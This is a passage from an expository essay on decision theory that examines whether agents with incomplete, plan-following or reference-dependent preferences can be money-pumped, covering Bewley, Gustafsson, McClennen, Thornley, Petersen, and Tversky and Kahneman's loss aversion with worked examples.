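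Bewley prevents this by assuming inertia, meaning that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for something it prefers. I then sell my ticket only for more than 60 cents, and if I don't have one, I buy one only for less than 30. The same assumption helps explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. They will bet only if one person's lowest estimate of the probability is higher than the other's highest.

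Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He says it would be equally rational to choose something that one can't rank against the status quo. So to predict whether an agent with gaps in its preferences will lose money, we have to know whether it follows the inertia rule, not just that it is rational.

The status quo can also be unclear. Suppose a candidate has no contract yet. The dean first asks whether she wants A. If she says no, he lets her choose between B and A−. The rule gives her no guidance at either point, because she has nothing to keep. She might turn down A, hoping for B, and then take A− because she can't rank it against B.

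One of Bewley's answers is to treat the agent's existing plan as its status quo. When an unexpected offer arrives, the agent changes its plan only if the new plan is better under every estimate. The new plan then becomes the status quo, and the proof above applies. If the agent foresees the offers, its successive choices may be intransitive, but it can't be pumped as long as it follows a plan that no other available plan beats under every estimate.

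Bewley also considers a looser version, in which the agent ignores possible offers until they arrive, and uses an example to show that this can be a mistake. In the example, the agent will earn either 3 or 5 units later and can borrow against that income now. The agent thinks the chance of the low income is between one in six and one in three. There is also a small chance that someone will offer the agent insurance, which pays 2 units if the income is low and costs 1 unit if it is high.

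He ignores the possibility of insurance and borrows 2 units, which is the best plan if the chance of a low income is one in three. When insurance is offered, he turns it down, because buying it would make him worse off in expectation if the chance is only one in six. If he had borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy a little insurance if he could, his expected utility would have been higher under every estimate he considers, however unlikely the offer was. Nobody has money-pumped him, but he has done worse than he could have by looking ahead. Bewley's only defense of the looser version is that nobody can plan for everything.

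### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes incomplete preferences as the decisions of a committee. His example is an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza. It always accepts an extra topping but won't swap one for the other. The agent acts like a committee of two, with one member who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms, each of whom can veto any change. Neither vetoes an extra topping, but one of them always vetoes a swap.

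Nobody can pump this committee, because each member has a utility function and approves a trade only if it doesn't lower that member's utility. To end up with a worse version of what it started with, the committee would have to make a trade that lowered at least one member's utility, and that member would reject it. Bewley's agent works in much the same way, with one member for each probability estimate.

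Wentworth argues that if there are finitely many options, a committee of this kind can represent any incomplete preferences that contain no cycle. The number of members in the smallest such committee is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members. His argument covers only choices without uncertainty, though he conjectures that it extends to gambles.

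Wentworth also applies the idea to financial markets. A market as a whole makes only trades that its traders agree to, so it doesn't waste money. But how it responds to an offer depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. He concludes that a market can be impossible to exploit without maximizing any single utility function. A later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, returns to this claim.

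The protection comes from the veto, not from having several members. If the pizza committee settled its disagreements by tossing a coin, it could swap one topping for the other and then pay to swap back. A committee of three that decided by majority vote could have cyclic preferences, as could someone who compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever does better on two.

### Trading one thing at a time

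So far, the agent has held one thing and exchanged it for another. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, identified subtler traps. *Choices without preferences* examines them by giving agents two goods that they can trade only one at a time. Suppose a collector judges paintings by beauty and historical interest, and prefers one to another only if it is better in both respects. She owns a portrait and a battle scene. A dealer offers her a coronation scene for the portrait and, separately, a landscape for the battle scene.

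| Painting | Beauty | Historical interest |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait (owned) | 6 | 3 |
| Battle scene (owned) | 3 | 6 |
| Coronation scene (offered for the portrait) | 4 | 7 |
| Landscape (offered for the battle scene) | 7 | 4 |

She refuses to trade the portrait for the coronation scene, which has more historical interest but less beauty. She also refuses to trade the battle scene for the landscape, which is more beautiful but has less historical interest. But if she had made both trades, she would own a landscape better than the portrait in both respects and a coronation scene better than the battle scene in both respects.

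Comparing whole collections at each step doesn't help her, because after only one swap she would have a pair she couldn't rank against her original pair. She would have to consider both offers together. The rule still keeps her from losing anything, since any swap it allows gives her a better painting and leaves the other one alone. But it no longer guarantees that she does as well as she could have, even though the dealer would have made both offers whatever she did.

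The supplement to *Choices without preferences* uses simulations to estimate how often this matters. Each simulated agent has two goods with two qualities each, and judges them as the collector does. In each of 50 rounds, it can exchange one of its goods for a random new one. The agents are paired, and both agents in a pair receive the same offers but handle unranked swaps differently. One type of agent decides at random every time, and another keeps the status quo. A third decides at random at first, but then follows its past choices and whatever they imply by transitivity.

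In a million runs of each comparison, agents that kept the status quo often ended with a better pair of goods than agents that decided at random, and ended with a worse pair in only 0.24% of runs. They never did better than agents that followed precedents, but did worse in only 0.34% of runs. In the rest, neither agent's pair was clearly better.

But following precedents requires a good memory. When each precedent had a 1% chance of being forgotten in every round, agents that kept the status quo sometimes did better, and when the chance was 10%, they did better much more often. Agents that declined unranked offers unless a precedent required them to accept were less sensitive to forgetting than those that started by choosing at random.

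These offers were random, not chosen by someone trying to exploit the agents. An exploiter could do far more damage to an agent that decides at random, because he could choose offers that lead it to worse and worse holdings. He could make an agent that keeps the status quo miss improvements, but he couldn't get it to trade its way to something worse than it started with.

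## Can an agent protect itself by keeping to a plan or remembering what it turned down?

An agent that keeps the status quo only has to know what it currently holds, but two other defenses rely on the past. An agent can settle on a plan at the start and keep to it, or it can remember the options it has turned down and refuse to end up with anything worse. A plan can protect even the first candidate, whose preferences are cyclic. Remembering suits the second candidate better, because her preferences have gaps rather than cycles.

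### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks the first candidate for $20 to let her keep A, then offers her B, then C. If she is resolute, she plans to refuse all three offers, keeps to that plan, and leaves with A and all her money. Rabinowicz describes a persistent exploiter who defeats agents with foresight, but he accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser.

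Most of this plan is easy to follow. Since she knows she will refuse C, turning down B gets her A, which she prefers to B. Turning down the first offer likewise gets her A instead of A−. She acts against a preference only at the last offer, where she keeps A although she prefers C. She could plan to end with B or C instead, but each plan contains one choice like this:

| Plan | Ends with | Choice against her preference |
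|---|---|---|
| Refuse all three offers | A | Refuses C at the third offer, though C ≻ A |
| Refuse two, then take C | C | Refuses B at the second offer, though B ≻ C |
| Refuse one, then take B | B | Refuses A− at the first offer, though A− ≻ B |

Her cyclic preferences don't settle which plan to adopt, but any of the three keeps her from paying the dean.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes McClennen's idea of resolute choice as cooperation among an agent's successive selves. An earlier self may commit the agent by ruling out certain choices, or a later self may follow an earlier one's recommendation, perhaps only up to a point. The selves aim for an undominated strategy, one that no other available strategy matches or beats in every case and beats in at least one. This aim is more demanding than never paying to return to an earlier position.

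We can think of the candidate as three selves, one for each offer. All three prefer A to A−, but if each acts on its own preference, they end up with A−. If the third self gives up C, they get A. Gustafsson argues against Hedden that a single agent should be able to coordinate with itself. This also supports McClennen, since keeping to a plan is one way to coordinate.

### Do lost options still count?

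Gustafsson rejects this kind of cooperation because he accepts decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. At the third offer, the candidate can still have A or C. Neither her earlier plan nor what she could have had matters, so she should take C. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that any cooperation between selves violates separability. A resolute agent therefore can't find its plan just by working backward from the last choice.

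Resolute choice looks more attractive when the agent has a clear favorite among the plans. Take the person who prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She has a ticket for a two-stage lottery. She has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first stage, and then a coin toss decides whether she wins $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is one in three.

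In Gustafsson's pump against such preferences, the exploiter asks the agent for a small fee to leave her alone. If she refuses and gets through the first stage, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore leaves her with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her ticket minus the fee. So she pays, although she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

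A resolute agent refuses both. She turns down the million, although she prefers it by then, because she liked the ticket best when she made her plan. Unlike the candidate with cyclic preferences, she gets the prospect she most wanted at the start.

Johanna Thoma used this case in 2020 to argue that money-pump arguments can rest on two incompatible standards for serving one's ends. The first is that an agent should always pursue the best prospect still open to it, which supports backward induction. The second is that it should do well by its preferences over the prospects open at the start, which supports judging whole plans. After the first stage, the ticket holder has to violate one of these standards. Gustafsson replies that this counts against the ticket holder's preferences, since the two standards never conflict for someone who maximizes expected utility.

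His reply works only if rationality requires meeting both standards. If only the starting prospects matter, she is right to turn down the million. If only the remaining prospects matter, she can't be faulted for paying the fee, because it gets her the best prospect she can expect. So someone who accepts just one standard needn't conclude that her preferences are irrational.

The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that branches of a decision tree an agent can no longer reach may still matter. In his example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Once the coin favors Abigail, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she could still give it to Benjamin. She seems to prefer this because Benjamin could have won the toss.

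Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the difference lies in what the mother can still bring about. He grants that past choices can change how good the present options are, as when a large lunch makes dinner less appealing. But he denies that a lunch someone could have had but didn't should make any difference. The disagreement is then about which past facts an agent may reasonably care about, and the mother's example can't settle that for someone who wants to keep a plan.

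### What holds the agent to its plan?

The candidate might refuse C even though she prefers it. David Gauthier defended this kind of choice by comparing the plan with having no plan. She gets A if she follows the plan, and would have ended with A− without it. Gustafsson, citing Michael Bratman, replies that this comparison no longer applies by the third offer, because her alternative is then C, which she prefers to A.

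He is right about what she can still get, but he assumes that nothing else matters. That is the principle in dispute, so his reply shouldn't persuade anyone who rejects separability. It does show that a defender of Gauthier has to accept that the candidate gives up something she wants more, even though nobody will punish her for taking it.

She could avoid that conflict by changing her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants C. Gustafsson finds this version in McClennen's early work. He counts it as a victory for the money-pump argument, as he does any escape that changes the preferences, and he raises two further objections:

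- Changing her preferences is an extra option that isn't part of the dean's original series of offers.
- Even if we add the option, we can suppose that changing her preferences costs her more than paying the dean. She would then pay him.

These objections show only that she would lose money in some possible situations. To predict what she will do, we need to know whether she can change her mind and how hard that would be. She will keep her $20 if she can change her mind and would rather go through the difficulty of doing so than lose the money.

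In Gustafsson's sense, someone has a preferential gap only if she would still fail to rank the options after comparing them, so options she hasn't compared yet don't form a gap. This is his reply to the suggestion that a gap might be easier to revise because she could fill it in when she first has to choose.

Or perhaps she can't break the plan once she has made it. Gustafsson thinks this gets planning wrong, because people who have made a plan still seem able to abandon it. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast was a different option from sailing past them free. Similarly, the candidate could give contract A to a lawyer with orders not to release it that day. That would protect her, but only if she had a lawyer, and the protection would come from him more than from her resolve.

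The remaining possibility is that she cares about being steadfast. McClennen once described this as a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Gustafsson answers that it should already be part of her overall preferences, like anything else she cares about. We can include it by describing the outcomes in more detail, as Machina and later McClennen did. At the third offer, she then chooses between A with her plan kept and C with her plan broken, and she may prefer the first.

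Gustafsson, citing John Broome, objects that merely having made a decision gives the agent no reason to stick to it. By the third offer, whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply. Even when she made the plan, she would have preferred choosing C to choosing A, setting aside that C would break the plan.

An agent who keeps her plans may be able to rely on herself, and exploiters may learn to leave her alone. These are good reasons to keep to a plan, but they concern the future, so separability already allows her to count them. They also don't help in this pump, because the dean makes no further offers. To keep A there, she has to value keeping her plan for its own sake. Many people do, and it isn't obvious that they are making a mistake.

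### Never taking less than what one turned down

An agent with gaps in its preferences can keep to a plan without this strain. In 1995, Rabinowicz described an agent that follows its plan unless it prefers to do something else. This policy protects the second candidate, who can't rank the research post (A) against the teaching post (B). She can plan to leave with A, or to swap once and leave with B, and she never prefers to abandon her plan. The policy doesn't help the first candidate, who prefers C to A at the last offer.

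Elliott Thornley proposes that she never choose an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. This rule doesn't require her to adopt a plan. In the single-souring pump, she may swap A for B. When the dean offers to sell A back to her for $20, she remembers that she could have kept A for free, so she refuses A− and keeps B. Status quo maintenance would also save her the $20, but Thornley's rule lets her move between posts she can't rank.

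He argues that this protects an agent against every money pump for incomplete preferences, without ever requiring it to act against a preference. His argument makes three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can use backward induction.

Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If Y and Z were both worse than X, it would have foreseen this and taken X. So if it goes on, at least one of them is not worse than X.

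Now suppose the rule forced the agent to act against a preference. It would have to refuse Y because X ≻ Y, and take Z even though Y ≻ Z. But then X ≻ Z by transitivity, so both Y and Z would be worse than X, which contradicts the previous step. The same reasoning extends to longer series.

The first candidate shows why transitivity matters. If she follows Thornley's rule in the Upfront pump and refuses A−, she can't then take B, because she prefers A− to B. Having refused B, she can't take C, because she prefers B to C. She keeps A without paying, but she has to refuse C even though she prefers it to A, which is just as demanding as resolute choice.

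Advance knowledge matters less when the agent can always keep what it holds. Suppose its current holding is no worse than anything it has turned down. If someone offers it something strictly better, it can accept, because by transitivity the new item is also no worse than anything it has turned down. If the offer isn't an improvement, it can refuse. Either way, it ends up with something no worse than anything it has turned down, even if the offer was a surprise.

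Thornley's rule can cause trouble, however, when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the second candidate turns down A for a coin toss that might win her a much better post. She loses the toss and has to choose between two posts that are both worse than A. Applied literally, the rule forbids both, even though she was only unlucky. A rule for such cases has to compare the plans she had at the start, including their risks.

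Others have defended refusing A− on different grounds. The candidate might use what game theorists call forward induction. She assumes that her earlier swap was rational, and the swap makes sense only if she now keeps B. Or she might follow Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, who argued that people can avoid money pumps by not paying for things they would regret having turned down for free. Gustafsson objects to both arguments because A is already lost by the second offer, so if she should regret anything, it is the first swap.

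### A pump that uses the agent's caution

Gustafsson therefore thinks the second candidate should refuse the first swap, even though she has nothing against B. His argument goes as follows:

1. Swapping A for B and then B for A− is irrational as a whole, because she pays for what she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
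3. The second swap isn't irrational. By separability, only B and A− matter at that point, and she doesn't prefer B.
4. So the first swap is irrational if she goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would have kept B.

He concludes that an agent should take an option now if continuing might leave it with a soured version of that option and can't lead to anything better. This protects the second candidate in the single-souring pump. But he then builds the Precaution Money Pump, which exploits her caution.

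The dean makes up to four offers, and the series ends as soon as she accepts one. She can pay $20 to keep A (A−). If she refuses, she can pay $40 to keep it (A−−). He then offers B for A, and finally B minus $20 (B−) for A. If she refuses everything, she keeps A for free. She can't rank any version of A against any version of B, and she works backward:

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing may lead to | Cautious choice |
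|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: B− for A | B− | A | Either |
| Third: B for A | B | A or B− | Accept: B− is worse than B, and A is no better |
| Second: pay $40 | A−− | B | Either |
| First: pay $20 | A− | A−− or B | Accept: A−− is worse than A−, and B is no better |

So she immediately pays $20 for a contract she already had. Unlike the single-souring pump, this one is forcing if we assume the cautious version of backward induction.

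But the argument for paying fails if she follows Thornley's rule. She won't take B− at the fourth offer, because she has already turned down B. She won't pay $40 at the second, because she has already turned down the chance to pay $20. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up with A or B. She prefers A to A− and can't rank B against A−, so if she is as cautious as before, she won't pay.

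This defense violates separability, since it rules out B− only because of an offer she can no longer accept. Gustafsson makes the same objection to Rabinowicz's planner. The candidate's only reason for not planning to take B− was that B was available and better. By the fourth offer, B is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about taking B−.

He may be right about that, but for Thornley's argument it is enough that she is also free to refuse B− and knows she will. Gustafsson anticipates this reply and answers that his own argument doesn't depend on what she expects to do. He would therefore call it irrational for her to swap A for B even if she were certain to keep B. This is hard to accept, because she would be exchanging one post for another she likes no less, for free, knowing that nothing else would happen.

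Rabinowicz has also challenged the assumption that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Suppose the candidate is undecided between two rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A− and A ≻ A− ≻ B. Swapping A for B fits the first ranking, and swapping B for A− fits the second. Together, the swaps leave her with A− instead of A, which is worse on both rankings. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the whole series can't guide her, because she never chooses a whole series at once. Thornley's rule can guide her, because it gives her something to check at the second swap. But under that rule, whether she may make the second swap depends on the past, so the dispute is again about separability.

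### Choosing among whole plans

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen works out a similar defense that also covers uncertainty. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems preferential gaps so that they will be willing to shut down. Petersen argues, against an objection from John Wentworth and David Lorell, that such gaps need not lead agents to choose strategies worse than others available to them.

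*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) describes a rule called Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that it likes less than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until it can eliminate no more.

The second step matters when preferences are not fully transitive. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and can't rank X against Z. Nothing beats Z directly, but Z is only as good as Y, and X beats Y, so Strong Maximality leaves only X. Bradley shows that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option exactly when the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle of preferences and indifferences with a strict preference in it. This requirement is weaker than transitivity,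 but it still excludes the first candidate.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each choice, the agent does two things:

1. It finds the plans that are strongly maximal among those still available.
2. If there are several, it sets aside those that had already lost to a better plan earlier on, and picks any of the others.

In the single-souring pump, the candidate prefers keeping A to the plan that ends with A−, so she rules out that plan at the start. After swapping A for B, she finds both B and A− acceptable, but she rejects A− because she has already ruled it out. In the Precaution pump, she rules out every plan at the start except those that end with A or B. The second step only breaks ties, so she never has to choose something she likes less.

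Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and an opportunist. The theorems cover different ways of looking ahead, all for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences:

| How the agent chooses | Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopically | Strong Maximality | Certainty | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss |
| Naively | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | It ends only with outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start |
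| Naively | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertainty, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | It never abandons an acceptable plan for one it would have rejected earlier |
| By backward induction | Strong Maximality | Certainty | It may fail to be an opportunist |
| By backward induction | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Certainty | It reaches an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start |
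| By backward induction | Dynamic Strong Maximality | Uncertainty, even if the chance of an event depends on later plans | It stays consistent over time |

Backward induction gives no answer when the agent can't rank two later options, so Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz. The agent considers each of those options in turn, works out what it should do earlier if it were going to choose that one, and then picks the best of the resulting plans. With ordinary Strong Maximality, this can still fail, because the agent compares options only within each part of the tree and may keep an inferior option when the one that beats it is in another part.

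The condition on chances fails when someone predicts what the agent will do. For example, a predictor might decide whether to put money in a transparent box based on whether he expects the agent to leave some of it behind. What the agent plans to do after seeing the box then affects the chance that the box is full. In such cases, the theorem doesn't cover naive choice, but it does cover backward induction with Petersen's rule.

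The candidate who lost the coin toss is also safe. Before the toss, she compares plans that specify what to do if she wins and if she loses. If it was acceptable to plan to take the toss and then choose the better remaining post, she can carry out that plan after losing, even though she would rather have had A.

Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute agents, since they never carry out a plan that was inferior when they adopted it. The theorems show that an agent with gaps can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains without acting against its preferences. None of them shows that ignoring the past would be irrational, so they don't refute Gustafsson's case for separability. Petersen also examines whether repeated choices would gradually make an agent with gaps act as if it had none, a process known as trammelling.

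### What the agent has to remember

A resolute agent has to remember its plan, including what to do after each chance event, but it doesn't need a record of the offers it has refused. It also has to expect to remember the plan. If the first candidate thinks she will have forgotten her plan by the third offer, she should expect to take C. The reasoning that led her to pay $20 at the start then applies again.

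Under Thornley's rule, the agent only has to remember the rejected options that aren't worse than another rejected option. If the second candidate has turned down both A and A−, she can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. But if she forgets A after swapping it for B, the dean can wait a month and sell A back to her.

Dynamic Strong Maximality requires an agent to record which plans have already lost. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can store the acceptable plans at the start, or pick one of them and remember only that. It then has no more to remember than a resolute agent, and if its preferences stay the same, it will never prefer to abandon the plan.

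## Do preferences that depend on what one owns protect against exploitation?

Many people like a thing more once they own it. Suppose a dean gives half of a group of similar candidates a research post and the other half a teaching post, and hardly anyone in either half wants to swap. Status quo maintenance explains this by saying that the candidates have fixed preferences that don't rank the two posts, so they keep the one they have. Behavioral economists usually explain it by saying that getting a post makes a candidate value it more.

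Such a candidate seems hard to exploit because she is reluctant to trade. But her preferences change with every trade she does make, and an exploiter might use those changes against her. *On money pumps* shows that inconsistent behavior can still be invulnerable to exploitation, so whether an exploiter can pump her depends on how her preferences change.

### When the holding only rules options out

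Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, developed a theory of rational choice that allows for attachment to the current holding. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, gave a more general version. The agent has one utility function, U, which doesn't depend on what it holds. Each holding x also has a set Q(x), containing x itself and whatever the agent would consider giving x up for. Faced with a set S of available options, the agent chooses as follows:

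- If it holds nothing, it picks the option in S with the highest U.
- If it holds x, it picks the option with the highest U among those in both S and Q(x).

Suppose a student's utility is 1 for a notebook, 2 for a mug and 3 for a lamp, and she can have any one of them:

| She holds | She considers | She chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | Lamp |
| Notebook | Notebook, mug | Mug |
| Mug | Mug, lamp | Lamp |
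| Lamp | All three | Lamp |

Her choices look inconsistent. When she holds the notebook, she takes the mug although the lamp is available, but once she has the mug, she swaps it for the lamp. Still, no series of trades can return her to the notebook with less money than she started with. At least one of those trades would have to lower her utility, and she never accepts such a trade because she always picks the option with the highest utility from a set that includes what she already holds.

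The argument works whatever the sets Q(x) contain. If Q(x) contains everything, the agent is an ordinary utility maximizer, and if it contains only x, the agent never trades. Both agents are safe from exploitation. So the student's attachment to what she owns doesn't protect her. Without it, she would be just as safe, and she would accept the lamp for her notebook, a trade she now refuses.

The 2005 model places more limits on what the agent will consider. If the agent would give up the notebook for the mug and the mug for the lamp, it must also consider giving up the notebook for the lamp, which rules out the student's pattern. Masatlioglu and Ok show that when there are finitely many options, this model is equivalent to scoring options on several criteria. The agent picks the option with the highest total score, but if it already holds something, it considers only options that score at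 least as high as that item on every criterion.

The collector of paintings could follow this rule. If she owned neither the portrait nor the coronation scene, she would choose the coronation scene, because its scores for beauty and historical interest add up to 11 and the portrait's add up to 9. Since she owns the portrait, she keeps it. She refuses the same swaps as Wentworth's committee, in which every member has a veto, but she can also use the rule to choose when she has nothing to keep.

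### When losses count more than gains

The best-known explanation of attachment to what one owns is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, applied this idea to choices without risk. In the simplest version, an agent that holds x compares it with y one attribute at a time and adds up the results:

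Value of moving from x to y = Σ vᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the amounts of attribute i, and vᵢ gives the value of a change in that amount. Once the agent accepts y, it measures further gains and losses from y.

Suppose first that every unit gained counts as 1 and every unit lost counts as λ, with λ at least 1. The agent accepts a trade only if its total gains, G, are greater than λ times its total losses, L. If it accepted a whole series of trades, we could add up these conditions:

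G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ > λ(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

If the series brought the agent back to where it started, its gains and losses along the way would cancel out, so the two sums in this formula would be equal and the left side couldn't be greater than λ times the right. If the agent also paid a fee, its losses would be greater than its gains, which is even further from what the formula requires. So this agent never accepts a series of trades that forms a cycle, and nobody can pump it.

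The agent can be exploited if λ is below 1, because losses then count less than gains. Suppose λ is 0.9. The agent would give up 1 apple for 0.95 of an orange, since 0.95 is greater than 0.9. It would then give up the 0.95 of an orange for 0.9025 of an apple, since 0.9025 is greater than 0.9 × 0.95, which is 0.855. After these two trades, it has lost almost a tenth of its apple.

When λ is 1 or more, every accepted trade increases the total of what the agent has, counting gains and losses equally. This total plays the same role as U in the model with three goods. Raising λ above 1 makes the agent refuse more trades without making it safer from exploitation.

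### How an exploiter can use diminishing sensitivity

Tversky and Kahneman also assume diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing five points at once therefore hurts less than losing one point five separate times, and an exploiter can use this difference.

Suppose a candidate scores contracts on six features: rank, office, research time, teaching load, holidays and parking. She counts a gain of t points on any feature as √t and a loss of t points as 2√t. The dean offers her a contract that is five points worse on one feature and one point better on each of the others. The five gains count as 5 in total, and the loss counts as 2√5, or about 4.47. The swap is worth about +0.53 to her, so she accepts. He then makes the same kind of offer for each of the other features in turn:

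| | Rank | Office | Research | Teaching | Holidays | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After swap 1 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| After swap 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After swap 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| After swap 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| After swap 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| After swap 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

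Over six swaps, each feature loses five points once and gains one point five times, so she ends with the contract she started with. The dean can charge a small fee for each swap. If she values money the same way she values the features, a fee of 0.05 units feels like a loss of 2√0.05, or about 0.45, and the swap is still worth about +0.08 to her. She pays 0.3 units in total for the six swaps.

He can take much more from her if he takes it in points. If each swap lowers one feature by six points instead of five, the loss counts as 2√6, or about 4.90, which is still less than 5. She accepts all six swaps and ends with a contract that is one point worse on every feature.

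Stronger loss aversion makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If losses counted three times as much as gains, she would refuse the swaps above, but the dean could use a contract with eleven features. Losing ten points on one feature would count as 3√10, or about 9.49, and gaining one point on each of the other ten would count as 10, so she would accept. In general, if losses count λ times as much as gains, the trick works when the number of other features is greater than λ².

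With λ = 2 and only five features, no series of swaps can pump her. Each swap can improve at most four features, so a total gain of G points counts as at most 2√G, reached when the gain is spread evenly over the four. A total loss of L points counts as at least 2√L, reached when the loss all falls on one feature. She therefore accepts a swap only if G is greater than L, so her total score rises with every swap and she can't return to where she started.

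Two goods can be enough, however, if the values are different. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, give an example with the following values (the fruit is added here):

| Change | Lose 2 | Lose 1 | Gain 1 | Gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | −14 | −13 | +12 | +13 |
| Oranges | −18 | −10 | +9 | +17 |

The agent starts with one apple and three oranges. Swapping an orange for an apple is worth 12 − 10 = +2, so it does this twice and has three apples and one orange. Swapping two apples for two oranges is then worth 17 − 14 = +3, so it makes that trade too and is back to one apple and three oranges. The agent accepts the large trade that reverses the two small ones because losing two apples at once hurts only slightly more than losing one.

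Diminishing sensitivity to losses causes these cycles. Munro and Sugden note that cycles can't occur if each vᵢ is strictly concave, meaning that its graph bends downward, so each further unit gained adds less value and each further unit lost subtracts more. The changes in each good add up to zero around a cycle, and concavity ensures that the values of those changes add up to zero or less, so the trades can't all have positive value. The same reasoning applies to the rule with a fixed λ of at least 1, because its graph is two straight lines that meet at a downward bend.

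### When the reference point moves

The pump with six features also depends on how quickly the candidate gets used to each new contract. If she kept measuring gains and losses from her original contract, she would accept the first swap, which is worth +0.53. The second would leave her four points down on two features and two points up on the other four. That is worth 4√2 − 8, or about −2.34, so she would refuse it.

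Munro and Sugden point out that a person's reference point might be what she is used to rather than what she owns. Someone who buys a newspaper every morning may feel a loss if she goes without one, even though she doesn't own it yet. A reference point based on habit may take a while to adjust after a trade, and the exploiter would have to wait until it did. But in the experiments Munro and Sugden review, owning a mug or a chocolate bar for a few minutes was enough to make people prefer it.

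A quickly moving reference point causes another problem in the simplest version of loss aversion, where only changes from the reference point matter. An agent willing to swap one apple for an orange will want to make the same swap again once its reference point has adjusted, and will continue until it has no apples left. Munro and Sugden regard this as unrealistic. Tversky and Kahneman's full theory is more general and doesn't require this behavior, though it still allows cycles.

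The pump also depends on the dean making his offers one at a time. If he showed the candidate the whole series in which each swap takes away six points, she would see that she loses a point on every feature and gets nothing in return.

### Assuming that cycles don't occur

Munro and Sugden exclude cycles by replacing diminishing sensitivity to losses with a condition called weak acyclicity. Under this condition, if an agent would willingly make a series of trades leading from x to y, it must not strictly prefer x once it owns y. They say diminishing sensitivity to losses isn't needed to explain the consumer behavior they review.

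The condition rules out money pumps. Since the agent prefers having more, it strictly prefers x to any bundle x− that contains less of some good and no more of any other. The condition therefore rules out any series of willing trades that leads from x to x−.

Munro and Sugden offer two reasons to expect people's preferences to be acyclic. One is that people who take part in markets might learn not to have preferences that others can exploit. The other is that reluctance to leave the status quo makes people less willing to make each trade in a cycle. In a cycle of two trades, the agent would have to prefer y when it owns x and x when it owns y, which is the opposite of status quo bias. But this reluctance isn't enough to prevent longer cycles. The agent in the apples and oranges example dislikes losing either fruit more than it likes gaining the same amount, and it still trades in a circle,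 so acyclicity has to be assumed separately.

They also give a family of preferences that satisfies it. In one member of the family, an agent that owns r₁ apples and r₂ oranges prefers whichever bundle (x₁, x₂) makes this sum smaller:

r₁^1.5 / x₁ + r₂^1.5 / x₂

An agent with four apples and four oranges refuses to swap them for nine apples and two oranges, because the sum would rise from 4 to about 4.89. An agent with nine apples and two oranges refuses the reverse swap, because its sum would rise from about 4.41 to 7.46.

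But the agent also has a long-run ranking that doesn't depend on what it owns, here √x₁ + √x₂. It puts the nine apples and two oranges (about 4.41) above the four of each (4). Every trade the agent accepts moves it up this ranking, so no series of offers could lead it to a bundle ranked lower than the one it started with. A dealer could lead it from four of each to nine and two by splitting the exchange into many tiny ones, each of which it would accept.

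Researchers haven't settled whether real people's preferences satisfy acyclicity. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence of cycles caused by diminishing sensitivity. Masatlioglu and Ok report that every numerical estimate they knew of for the loss-aversion model shows some diminishing sensitivity. Both could be true, because diminishing sensitivity doesn't always produce a cycle, and an exploiter would still have to find the right trades and offer them in the right order.

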